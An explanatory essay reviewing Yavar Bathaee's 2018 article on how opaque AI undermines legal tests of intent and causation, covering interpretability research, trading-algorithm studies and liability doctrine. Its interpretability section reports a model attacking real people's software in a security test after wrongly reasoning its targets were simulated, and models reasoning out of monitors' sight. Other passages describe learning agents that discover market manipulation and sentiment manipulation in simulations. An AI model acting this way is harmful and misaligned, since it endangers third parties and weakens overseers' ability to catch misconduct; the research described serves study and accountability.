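# Yavar Bathaee's "The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation" (2018)

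## The article and what it means by a black box

Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) is an American law review article about artificial intelligence and legal liability. Courts settle many cases by finding out what a person intended or could have foreseen. Bathaee argues that they will often be unable to do this when a machine-learning system made the decision and nobody, not even its makers, can explain or predict what it does. Firms and agencies that use such systems could then escape liability for conduct the law forbids. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale in which the proof a court requires depends on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it.

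The article appeared in the Spring 2018 issue of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* (volume 31, number 2, pages 889–938). Bathaee was then an associate at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell and held a law degree and a degree in computer science and engineering. About ten of the article's fifty pages explain algorithms before it discusses legal doctrine. Other scholars had noticed that AI fit poorly with particular rules about intent, but Bathaee knew of no earlier attempt to treat the problem in detail or propose a general solution.

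### The legal vocabulary

Bathaee takes his definition of intent from Dan Dobbs's treatise on torts (civil wrongs). A person intends a result if they act in order to produce it or know with substantial certainty that it will follow. Scienter is the guilty state of mind that plaintiffs and prosecutors must prove in US securities-fraud cases. Foreseeability is a looser standard, used mainly in negligence. It is met if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated that kind of harm, even if the defendant did not.

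The burden of proof determines who loses when there is too little evidence. In a civil suit, the claimant usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A system that nobody can explain therefore hurts whichever side has to explain it, usually the side that brought the case.

The timing of a US civil suit makes this worse, because the claimant has to allege intent before seeing the logs, the test results or the model, all of which the defendant holds. Once the complaint is filed, the defendant can immediately move to dismiss it. The judge then assumes for the moment that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Normally only a claimant who survives that step reaches discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under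 oath. Private securities-fraud suits are stricter. Under a 1995 statute, the complaint must set out facts that support a strong inference of scienter, and discovery generally waits until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss. Bathaee notes that some early suits over high-speed trading programs were dismissed at this stage, even though most of those programs ran on fixed rules that people had written.

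### Where the opacity comes from

Bathaee writes about programs that learn from data, and uses university admissions to show how they differ from rule-based programs. A rule-based program might multiply an applicant's SAT score by ten and grade average by six, adjust for the difficulty of the school, and admit the top tenth. Anyone can read that rule. A learning program receives the same figures and past admission decisions, and works out its own way to tell admitted applicants from rejected ones.

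What a machine-learning algorithm learns can be opaque for either of two reasons. Bathaee calls one of them complexity and illustrates it with deep neural networks. These consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each unit weights the numbers it receives, adds them up and passes on a result, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. No line of code in the finished network contains the rule it follows. Thousands of units produce each decision together, and although a cluster of them may correspond to something recognisable, such as an eye in a photograph, what they encode often means nothing to a human observer. Bathaee compares this with riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to write instructions for it.

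The other reason is dimensionality, which the article illustrates with the support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of program. Suppose the program has to sort people into men and women by height and weight. With everyone plotted on a graph, it draws the dividing line that leaves the widest gap on either side, because that line will probably work best on new people. With a third variable the boundary becomes a plane, and with a thousand variables there is still a boundary but no one can picture it.

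This second argument is weaker than it looks, because people may still be able to explain a boundary that nobody can picture. If the boundary is flat, the model is a thousand weights and a constant. Each variable's contribution to a decision is its weight multiplied by its value, so the contributions are easy to rank. A curved boundary, which a standard technique called the kernel trick allows, is harder to explain because the effect of one variable depends on the values of the others. Bathaee mentions curved boundaries but mostly stresses the difficulty of visualisation. Bathaee concedes in a footnote that a mathematical description exists, but adds that in many cases even an expert could probably not give it, let alone translate it for a jury.

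### Strong and weak black boxes

Bathaee defines the black box problem in general as an inability to fully understand an AI's decision-making together with an inability to predict its outputs. One can exist without the other. For example, a firm might know from testing that its trading program cancels 2% of its orders within a second but have no idea why. That rate may be all a court needs to decide whether the cancellations were foreseeable.

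Bathaee then divides black boxes into strong and weak ones. A strong black box is an AI whose decision-making is "entirely opaque to humans". Even by reverse engineering its outputs afterwards, nobody can determine how it arrived at a decision, what information was "outcome determinative", or how the variables rank in importance. A weak black box is also opaque, but people can probe it to obtain "a loose ranking of the importance of the variables", which gives them a limited and imprecise ability to predict what it will do. Bathaee argues that intent and causation tests fail outright for most strong black boxes but still work, with difficulty, for some weak ones.

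A ranking is less useful than it sounds. A hypothetical bank's lending program, for example, looks at two facts about each applicant: whether they have a long-standing account with the bank and whether they missed a payment in the past year. The program refuses anyone with a risk score of 50 or more.

| Long-standing account | Missed payment | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 | Refuse |
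| No | Yes | 65 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 10 | Lend |
| Yes | Yes | 55 | Refuse |

Having an account changes the score by 50 points for people with clean records and by 10 for people with a missed payment, an average of 30. A missed payment changes it by 45 points for account holders and by 5 for people without an account, an average of 25, so the account ranks first. But for the customer in the bottom row, the missed payment decided the case. Without it, the score would have been 10 and the bank would have lent. Without the account, the score would have been 65 and the bank would still have refused, so the account was helping the applicant. The ranking also depends on the mix of customers. If four applicants in five held accounts, the average for missed payments would rise to 37 and they would rank first.

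The question has no simple answer for the applicant in the second row, because only changing both facts reverses the refusal.

The example supports Bathaee's warning that the user of a weak black box may be unable to say whether a given piece of information was decisive. It also exposes a gap in the argument, because two extra runs of the program settled that question for the bottom-row customer, and anyone with enough access to produce the ranking could have made them. Real systems are harder to test, since thirty yes-or-no inputs have over a billion combinations, many of which describe no applicant who could exist. But the definitions present this as a difference in kind, when it is a difference in degree and in how much work the testing takes.

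### Is any model a strong black box?

Methods for this sort of probing predate the article. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced LIME, a method designed to explain individual predictions of any classifier. LIME generates many slight variations of a case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. It treats the inputs with large weights as the important ones for that case. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a formula from game theory to calculate how much each input moved a prediction away from the average. For the bottom-row customer, with the four kinds of applicant equally common, SHAP assigns +17.5 points to the missed payment and −10 to the account, correctly attributing the result to the missed payment.

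Both methods work without looking inside the model, but they require a working copy of it and the inputs it received. Anyone who has kept the model and can run it can therefore always extract some ranking, which makes the box at most a weak one by Bathaee's definition. In practice, a box would be strong because the version used was deleted, its inputs were not logged, it relied on a live data feed that nobody can replay, or its owner refuses access. These are matters of record-keeping and litigation, and a legislature or a judge can address most of them, for instance by requiring firms to keep a copy.

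Bathaee would object to this. The article says that problems in an AI will be undetectable without access to it and the ability to probe it, and that even with access the AI "may be a complete black box". The objection has some merit, because probing can produce a useless answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes several sources of uncertainty in LIME. One is sampling, since the explanation depends on which nearby inputs the method happens to draw. Two experts could use LIME honestly and give a jury different rankings of the variables. An AI agent that has worked for three days across e-mail, databases and websites has no short list of variables to rank. So the strong category still includes cases where probing yields nothing stable, but it looks much smaller than the article implies.

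In footnote 65, Bathaee calls both types of black box "idealizations" and says that real AI may show only some of the constraints. Later sections of the article still rely on the distinction, so it matters how often real systems are close to the strong type.

### Interpretability in late 2026

Interpretability researchers try to look inside the model, which probing treats as sealed, and their results bear directly on what Bathaee said about complexity. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been too pessimistic about individual neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023 explained about 1.7% of neurons by its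 most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the estimate depends on the thresholds chosen.

Other work published that November has similar findings. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Using only a description, a judge model could distinguish a passage that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also report that some neurons have several unrelated roles. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons has unrelated triggers but an effect that is easy to describe. It adds the name "John" to answers about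 John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to answers about who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

If these results hold up, Bathaee's claim that neurons mostly encode things unintelligible to people is out of date. His claim that decisions are spread over a great many neurons is better supported. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved mostly relate to that fact. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many neurons a model must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. This is a first post from a little-known group, and it does not test the 90% estimate. Still, the largest count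 is within the range Bathaee gave in 2018 for the largest whole networks, which was hundreds of thousands of neurons. Even someone who understood each of those neurons would still have to explain how they combined.

Bathaee's article assumes that a black-box AI cannot communicate its reasons. Current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language as they work, and developers use other models to read it and catch misconduct. This is a kind of evidence that Bathaee did not expect, but it is getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. One reason, according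 to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey's team has meanwhile moved away from its old aim of fully decomposing networks, partly because it is now needed to help investigate actual incidents.

The reasons a model writes down can also be bad. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people's software during a security test at the institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A lawyer would therefore have weak grounds for treating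 that reasoning text like a defendant's e-mails.

### What a court would need

The claim that 90% of neurons have one main job describes a network in general, but a judge has to decide about one refusal or one cancelled order, made by whichever version was running that day. Even an excellent scientific account of a network can be useless for deciding that dispute. Federal judges also screen expert evidence. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, they consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the expert's method and how often it errs.

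In another respect, courts need much less than scientists do. They find intent without a map of the defendant's brain. On the civil standard of proof, the two reruns in the lending example would be strong evidence that a missed payment caused the refusal, and they require no interpretability research. Ashley Deeks argued in an essay in volume 119 of the Columbia Law Review that judges should demand explanations of algorithmic outcomes. A limited explanation of this kind is often possible if the model and its inputs still exist.

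Rerunning the program two years later can establish what it did and which input tipped its decision, but the case may depend on what its owner knew at the time. Machines have no intent, as Bathaee says, so the relevant state of mind is that of the person who built or used the system. An owner who had never run the test may have known very little.

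## The argument that opaque AI defeats tests of intent

*United States v. Coscia* was the first criminal prosecution for spoofing, or placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade on them. For example, Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, would place a small order to sell and then much larger orders to buy. Other traders' programs treated the large orders as real demand and raised their prices. Coscia's small order filled at the higher price, and he cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second.

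The prosecution had an unusually good witness in Jeremiah Park, who wrote the software. He testified that Coscia had asked for something that worked "like a decoy" and would pump the market. The code fitted that description, because it cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or when someone began to fill them, or once the small orders had filled completely. Nobody who wanted a trade would write an order that is cancelled when another trader accepts it. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017, and it was still the only criminal conviction for spoofing when Bathaee wrote his paper.

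If Coscia had instead trained a neural network to make money, there might have been no conversation about decoys, no cancellation rule in the code and nothing for Park to tell the jury. There would still be order records, and Coscia's were damning, with an order-to-fill ratio of 1,600% when other traders had 91%. Bathaee expects more sophisticated programs to leave a less obvious pattern. If a program traded legitimately 90% of the time and spoofed the other 10%, its owner could point to hundreds of thousands of genuine trades. That is a weak defence on its own, because an analyst can pick out the large orders that vanish whenever a small order on the other side fills. But the pattern proves only what the program did, and the federal ban on spoofing in commodities markets requires intent to cancel. The regulator that enforces the ban said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough.

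### A program told only to make money

Bathaee imagines a neural network that trades shares. Its designer gives it live and historical prices, news feeds and a Twitter account, and tells it only to maximise profit. Within months it makes money consistently. It withdraws many of its orders soon after placing them, and it has started to retweet news articles before and after it trades. The designer cannot tell what either behaviour contributes. Then a share it frequently trades crashes within seconds, and the program profits. Investors sue, alleging that it manipulated the market with phantom orders and spread false statements by retweeting them.

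The manipulation claim requires what Bathaee calls effect intent, which means that someone must have intended the prohibited result. The designer asked only for profit, which is lawful, and failing to forbid spoofing is careless at most. If the program is a weak black box, probing it might reveal what kind of tweet it responded to, but in Bathaee's view would not reveal the whole strategy. Bathaee concludes that under a test of effect intent there will "almost never be any liability".

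Knowing with substantial certainty that a result will follow also counts as intending it, so this defence is strongest on the program's first day of trading. A designer who has read a month of order logs full of phantom orders, and leaves the program running, can no longer claim to be surprised by them. The strength of the defence therefore depends largely on how readily trading programs learn to place such orders, and on whether people in the business know that they do.

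### Experiments with trading programs

One such experiment appears in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, a 2021 draft by the law professors Michael Barr and Gabriel Rauterberg and the computer scientists Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman. They simulated a stock market in which a program trades and also holds a contract tied to a benchmark, the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). The VWAP is the total amount paid for shares divided by the number of shares traded.

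An example with invented figures shows why a trader might be tempted to push up the VWAP. Suppose that 10,000 shares trade in a day at $100 each, so the VWAP is $100. A trader who has agreed to sell 100,000 shares at that day's VWAP then buys another 2,000, driving up the price and paying $103 on average. The VWAP becomes (10,000 × 100 + 2,000 × 103) / 12,000, or $100.50, and the trader collects an extra $50,000 on the contract. If the price falls back to $100 the next day and the trader sells the 2,000 shares, the trader loses $6,000 on them.

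The program discovered this trade-off without being told to look for it. Rauterberg (2025) recounts in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that its only goal was profit, and it learned to trade heavily at a loss because its gains on the benchmark contract exceeded those losses. The team used two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. One, a deep Q-network, estimates the eventual payoff of each action on a fixed menu and picks the best. The other, deep deterministic policy gradient, uses one network to select any action within a range and a second to estimate that action's value.

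Outsiders on the other side of the benchmark were the main losers. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2022), a technical version of the study, Shearer and Rauterberg found that the manipulator's surplus from trading fell while its surplus from the benchmark rose significantly. According to Rauterberg, the other traders have no incentive to report the manipulator because they benefit from its trading losses.

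A simulation like this is weak evidence about real markets. The background traders followed simple "zero-intelligence" rules, so they could not learn to spot the manipulator and trade against it. The researchers had also given the program a contract whose value it could change by trading. A bank that did the same would have little excuse for failing to foresee manipulation, since traders were already known to have rigged Libor, an interest-rate benchmark, to profit from contracts tied to it.

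*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, July 2026) tested a program with no outside contract. The program had to start and finish with no shares, so it could not simply bet on a rising price. In the simulated market, an order ten times the size moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. Ten small purchases therefore push the price up far more than one sale of the same total size pushes it down, and a trader can exploit this by buying slowly and selling fast.

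The program learned to do so when prices were moderately volatile, even from limited data. It also beat a conventional method that knew the correct equations for the market but had to estimate their parameters from the same amount of data. Neither method found the opportunity when volatility was high, and the conventional method did better when it was low. Here too the set-up favoured manipulation, because prices otherwise moved at random and there was no honest way to make money on average. Telling the program to make a profit therefore came close to telling it to manipulate the market.

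Bathaee's retweeting program also has a counterpart in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025). In that study, a simulated trading agent controlled a language model that could post to a social media feed read by other traders. The agent learned to raise its profits by manipulating the sentiment of its posts.

Some of this work suggests that firms could foresee that their trading programs might learn to manipulate the market. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) derives the conditions under which a learning algorithm will take up spoofing, and finds that conditions on Nasdaq favour it. These conditions are easy to estimate, so a firm could check them before switching its program on. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulates 1,160 full market days to test whether spoofing is possible and profitable,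 as a first step towards training an agent not to do it. Spoofing harmed the simulated high-frequency traders, which used the order book to predict prices, and up to a limit, larger spoofing orders harmed them more.

All this makes Bathaee's scenario more realistic and weakens the designer's defence. A firm that deployed a profit-maximising trading program in 2018 could plausibly say it had never imagined the program would manipulate anything, but a firm deploying one now would find that much harder to say.

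### Recklessness and willful blindness

The law does not always require strict intent, so it matters what a firm should have imagined. The retweeting claim relies on Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. In 2007 the Supreme Court observed that every federal appeals court to consider the question had accepted recklessness as scienter, the state of mind the rule requires, although the Supreme Court has not decided the question itself. Recklessness usually requires an extreme departure from ordinary care and a danger of misleading investors that the defendant knew about or could hardly have missed. Giving a profit-seeking program a live Twitter account, with no check on whether what it repeats is true, might well be reckless by that definition.

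Bathaee turns to recklessness only near the end of the article, when proposing a remedy. Bathaee writes that blind reliance on an AI whose decisions and effects the user cannot understand or foresee may itself be evidence of scienter or willful blindness. A footnote gives the example of a trader whose program frequently places and then cancels orders. The trader may come to suspect spoofing, and may be willfully blind if they do not then monitor or limit the program. The program is very nearly the one in the original hypothetical. Bathaee places the example under AI that people supervise and treats autonomous AI separately, but the earlier prediction that there would almost never be liability was not limited to autonomous AI.

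Neither doctrine covers every defendant. Willful blindness requires that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so it doesn't apply to an owner who never tested for spoofing because he never thought about it. Recklessness is also less useful against the phantom orders than against the retweets because, as Rauterberg notes, courts in manipulation cases read scienter as intent. When the trades took place openly on the market, some courts also require proof that the trades had no legitimate economic reason.

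Hal Ashton, a computer scientist who takes up Bathaee's categories, would look for intent in the program itself. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) bases its definitions on criminal law. One useful rule is that people directly intend the steps they need to take to reach their goal. In a 1960 English case, a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt an official. By the same reasoning, a program that pushes up a benchmark to profit from a contract intends to push it up.

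Ashton does not claim that intent in a program proves intent in its owner, but thinks it could be useful evidence when an owner pleads ignorance. An English trial judge once told a jury that they could not take off the top of a man's head and look at his intent, but Ashton points out that an investigator can look inside an algorithm. However, some programs contain no explicit prediction to find. Ashton gives the example of model-free reinforcement learning, and both methods in the benchmark experiment are of that type. There is also a legal gap, because an owner can be an accessory only to somebody else's crime, and an algorithm cannot commit one.

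### Appraisals and other opinions

Tests of basis intent examine a person's reasons for doing or believing something. Bathaee's main example is a bank that uses AI to appraise houses, issues mortgages on them and sells investors securities backed by those mortgages. The appraised values stated in the offering documents turn out to be wrong, and an investor sues under the Securities Act of 1933. Banks used simpler valuation programs in this way during the housing bubble of 2005–2008.

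Section 11 of that act covers false statements in the registration documents a company files before selling securities, and it normally requires no proof of intent. The bank's state of mind matters here because courts treat valuations as opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. Bathaee thinks the bank will nearly always be able to say it believed its appraisals, since it had built a sophisticated machine and checked it against past data.

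Under *Omnicare*, investors can also sue over an honest opinion if it misleads by leaving out facts about how the speaker reached it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Bathaee argues that opacity defeats these claims too. If an investor complains that the AI ignored the size of the houses, the bank can answer that it supplied the square footage. Nobody can prove that the AI gave that figure too little weight, so the bank would be "functionally immune" from such claims.

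This is the least convincing part of the argument. The kind of rerun that settled the lending example would work here too, and an expert could compare the results with actual sale prices. More importantly, the second *Omnicare* route compares what a reasonable investor would assume about the speaker's inquiry with what the speaker actually did or knew, so it doesn't really test the speaker's state of mind. For an AI appraisal, the relevant facts are whether the bank tested the model on recent sales, what error rate it found and whether its staff objected. A plaintiff can prove all of these without explaining how the model works internally. Bathaee acknowledges in a footnote that the immunity assumes appropriate design and testing.

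Bathaee also drafts a disclosure that might protect the bank. In it, the bank says that its valuations are opinions based on state-of-the-art AI, "tested to industry standards" and supplied with all the information a human appraiser could want. But a bank that had skipped the tests would have made a false statement of fact.

It is hard for the investor to find any of this out before filing. Bathaee's argument is stronger here, because under *Omnicare* the complaint must identify particular facts about the speaker's inquiry or knowledge. Still, some investors have managed to do this. Zillow, a property website, used pricing algorithms to buy and resell houses until late 2021, and shareholders sued when the business collapsed. In *Barua v. Zillow Group* (2022), a federal judge in Seattle let part of the fraud case proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that Zillow credited its results to better pricing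 and lasting improvements in its operations while employees were raising the algorithm's offers in order to buy more houses. They relied partly on accounts from former employees to show what managers knew.

An Ohio judge made a similar partial ruling in 2023, in a suit over what the online lender Upstart had told investors about its AI lending model. The model is plausibly a black box. *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets* (Fletcher and Le, 2022) reports that Upstart's models use 1,500 variables. Yet both groups of plaintiffs only had to allege that what executives said about the algorithm differed from what they knew, and didn't have to explain how it weighed its inputs.

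Both rulings were on motions to dismiss, so they do not establish that either company committed fraud. Zillow is an easier case than Bathaee's bank, because people had intervened in the pricing and could talk about it. A company that left its model alone might have no such witnesses, though it would probably still have test results and complaints.

Bathaee's later article, *Artificial Intelligence Opinion Liability* (2020), still maintains that opacity insulates many AI-assisted opinions from liability. But it also sets out what courts should examine: how much people supervised the AI and deferred to it, how they trained and tested it, and what limits they placed on it. Bathaee accepts that these facts may show recklessness, and argues that scienter should be sufficient for liability but not necessary. On this account, state of mind is often hard to prove, which is more defensible than the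 claim that tests of intent become impossible to satisfy.

### A monopolist's reasons

US courts also examine a company's reasons in antitrust cases. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen refused to sell lift tickets to the owner of the fourth, even at full retail price. The refusal made no business sense unless the aim was to hurt a competitor, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company. Later courts have required plaintiffs in such cases to prove that the monopolist had no legitimate justification, or that the one it offers is a pretext.

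Bathaee imagines a dominant software company that uses AI to remove badly performing features from its next product. The AI removes a feature that a competitor's product depends on. It may have done so because the feature slowed the software down, or because the company had given it profit figures and harming competitors turned out to be profitable. The company may also have deployed the AI because it expected this result. If the AI is a black box, Bathaee says, a court cannot determine which explanation is true by examining the AI afterwards.

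A court can investigate the reason for a feature without knowing what happened inside the AI. Engineers can run the software with and without the feature, and if removing it makes no difference to performance, the official reason looks like a pretext. Investigators can read the objective that the company set and the data it supplied. People presumably also approved the change before the product shipped, and they can testify.

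Opacity may even hurt the monopolist. In the *Microsoft* case of 2001, a federal appeals court held that once the plaintiff has shown harm to competition, the monopolist must offer a justification. It also said that courts should focus on the conduct's effect and that intent matters mainly as a guide to that effect. A company that can say only that its AI recommended the change has offered little justification. Bathaee's argument is stronger for refusals to deal, where the plaintiff has to disprove the justification.

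This argument concerns one company's reasons for its own conduct. Much of the later work on algorithms and antitrust is about whether competing firms' pricing programs can collude, and the usual difficulty there is finding an agreement.

### Discriminatory intent

Bathaee uses "gatekeeping intent" to describe intent tests that a claimant must pass before a case can go forward. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law that burdens one race more than another does not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection unless there was discriminatory intent. Bathaee applies this to a judge who uses AI trained on past sentences. If those sentences were biased and postcodes correlate with race, the AI may reproduce the bias through postcodes. A defendant could show that the recommendations are harsher for one race, but the judge who follows them has no discriminatory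 intent, so the defendant's challenge would probably end before any expert could examine the system.

Recklessness is not enough to prove discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court explained in 1979 that such intent means choosing a course of action because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A court system that knew its sentencing tool was harsher on black defendants, but kept the tool because it predicted reoffending well, could still be found to lack discriminatory intent.

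Bathaee's conclusion holds up best for claims under the *Davis* test, but opacity has little to do with it. As Bathaee notes, the test already defeats many claims about decisions made entirely by people. A one-page sentencing formula that openly used postcode would also survive the test unless someone had chosen the formula in order to discriminate.

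## The argument about causation, and the case against strict liability and transparency rules

Many claims do not depend on intent. A pedestrian hit by a careless driver, for example, has to prove only that the driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Bathaee argues that black-box AI also makes causation harder to prove.

Conduct-regulating causation, as Bathaee calls it, determines how far liability reaches. The main example is proximate cause, which limits liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. This encourages people to guard against foreseeable dangers without making them liable for freak accidents. But a black-box AI may act on a pattern no human would notice, or faster than any human could. If its creator cannot foresee the effects, Bathaee reasons, "a reasonable person cannot either". The test would then be "an arbitrary cutoff", unrelated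 to how careful anyone had been. As real-world evidence, Bathaee cites the flash crashes of the preceding years, in which fairly simple trading algorithms reacted to one another and moved prices further than anyone was likely to have predicted.

### What a developer has to foresee

The law requires less foresight than this. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. If she drops it and breaks her toe, he is not liable, because the danger that made his act careless was that she might shoot someone. If she fires it and the shot hits a neighbour after an improbable ricochet, he probably is liable, because he had to foresee the kind of harm but not how it would happen.

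By the same reasoning, the harm from the profit-seeking trading program is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have expected such a program to manipulate prices somehow, even without predicting phantom orders. Recent experiments make it hard to deny that one would. The law firm Hogan Lovells observes that what was unforeseeable one year may be foreseeable the next.

It is still difficult to decide how broadly to describe the harm, and the choice affects whether it counts as foreseeable. Hardly anyone could have foreseen a particular sequence of orders in a particular share, but anyone can foresee that an AI might do something bad. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, favours a broad description when an AI pursues goals other than the ones people gave it, because AI companies release their products knowing about this problem and could use a narrow description to escape liability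 altogether. Lior cites the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys the world as a sign that catastrophe is foreseeable. That goes too far, because if a general warning about AI were enough to make a harm foreseeable, proximate cause would exclude almost nothing. The cutoff would be as arbitrary as Bathaee says, but in the claimant's favour. "Manipulating prices" is a better level of description because a developer can test for it and restrict it.

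Bathaee's argument is stronger for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that a foundation model's developer will struggle to foresee how people might misuse or modify it because it can do so many things, while a narrow model's developer has few misuses to consider.

### The investor and the sham research project

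Bathaee's other category, conduct-nexus causation, covers tests that require a link between the defendant's conduct and the claimant's injury, such as reliance. In his example, a large investor uses a black-box AI to choose privately traded securities and buys into a company that has lied about an important research project that is a sham. To win a fraud suit, the investor has to show that the lie influenced the purchase. It can prove that the AI received the company's accounts, including the research spending, but the AI may have given those figures no weight. A human fund manager could testify about what influenced the decision and hand over e-mails. Bathaee adds that shifting the burden of proof would not help, because the company would be equally unable to show whether the lie influenced the purchase.

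The investor's best evidence is a saved copy of the model from the day of the purchase, which Bathaee calls a snapshot. Suppose an expert runs the copy 100 times on the original data and it buys 92 times. The expert then replaces the false research figures with true ones, and it buys 15 times. The drop would be strong evidence of reliance on the false figures. If the copy still bought 90 times, the investor should lose on this point. Without the copy, the expert might be testing a later version that behaves differently because it has learned from new data.

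Bathaee accepts that a snapshot could save the claim if the AI is a weak black box, as most models are when a working copy survives. Deciding which inputs to change is harder, because if the company had told the truth, its press coverage and the price of its securities would also have been different, and the AI may have used both. The two sides' experts could make different assumptions about what would have happened and get different answers.

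The investor in this example runs the AI, so it can usually solve the evidence problem by keeping a copy of the model. An investor that rents a model would have to negotiate for a copy if the provider retires old versions. The example also doesn't extend to shares traded on an efficient public market, where courts allow a presumption that investors relied on the market price. That may be why Bathaee chose private securities.

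### The landowner and the drilling rules

Bathaee's other example of conduct-nexus causation concerns standing, the constitutional requirement that anyone suing in federal court have an injury "fairly traceable" to the conduct they complain about. In this hypothetical, a federal agency uses a strong black box to allocate oil-drilling rights and bases its regulations on the results. The drilling damages neighbouring land, and its owner sues the agency. Courts often examine standing at the start of a case, before the owner can obtain the agency's records. Bathaee argues that the owner will be unable to trace the damage to a regulation based on an opaque optimisation.

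This argument confuses the link between the AI's reasoning and the regulation with the link between the regulation and the damage. The owner has to show only the second, and can allege that the agency's rule opened the plot to drilling, that a company drilled there and that the drilling caused the damage. The AI's reasons for picking that plot are irrelevant to standing, just as an official's method would be if he had drawn lots. Bathaee relies on a 1976 case in which poor patients challenged a tax ruling on hospitals and lost, but in that case it was unclear whether the hospitals had turned patients away because of the ruling. By contrast, an oil company that drills under a federal licence could not lawfully have drilled without it.

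Opacity matters later in the case, when it mostly hurts the agency. Federal courts can strike down a regulation as arbitrary if the agency cannot give a satisfactory explanation for it, and "the AI recommended this plot" is unlikely to satisfy them.

### Harm with many contributors

Some scholars think the number of people involved is a bigger obstacle than opacity. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) argues that human control over AI still exists but is spread among the people who design a system, choose its data, adapt it and use it. A court then has to decide whose act or omission mattered.

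For example, a diagnostic AI misses a tumour and the patient suffers $100,000 of harm. The developer, the hospital that adapted the model and the clinic that used it were all careless, but only one of their mistakes caused the error. Based on the evidence, there is a 45% chance that it was the developer's, 35% the hospital's and 20% the clinic's. If the patient must show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the harm, none of them is liable. Under proportional liability, which Kim discusses as an existing way of handling uncertain causes, they would pay $45,000, $35,000 and $20,000.

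However, Kim says that assessing each factor behind those percentages requires proper documentation of the model's training and operation, and access to that documentation. If the records are missing or nobody can interpret them, Bathaee's problem returns. Kim also emphasises that most machine-learning applications have specific tasks and are constrained by their design, which is less reassuring about general-purpose agents.

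Lior suggests another existing doctrine, market share liability. Courts developed it for DES, a drug that harmed people many years after their mothers had taken it, when few could tell which company had made the pills. Each manufacturer paid according to its share of the market. The doctrine would rarely help with AI, because most people know which chatbot they used. AI models also aren't interchangeable the way DES pills were, since two companies' models can give different answers to the same question. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to extend the doctrine beyond DES.

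Abraham and Sharkey reply most directly to the black-box objection in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026). They argue that courts can apply much of tort law by judging the outcome and the defendant's conduct, without reconstructing the AI's decision. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian in clear weather, a court can ask whether the design was defective or whether the company tested the car reasonably, even if it doesn't know which neurons failed to detect the pedestrian.

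Courts have begun to hear claims of this kind. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls the ruling a game-changer, though it decided only a motion to dismiss. The law firm Jones Walker reports that Character.AI and Google have since settled multiple suits over harm to users, but a settlement does not establish whether a design was defective.

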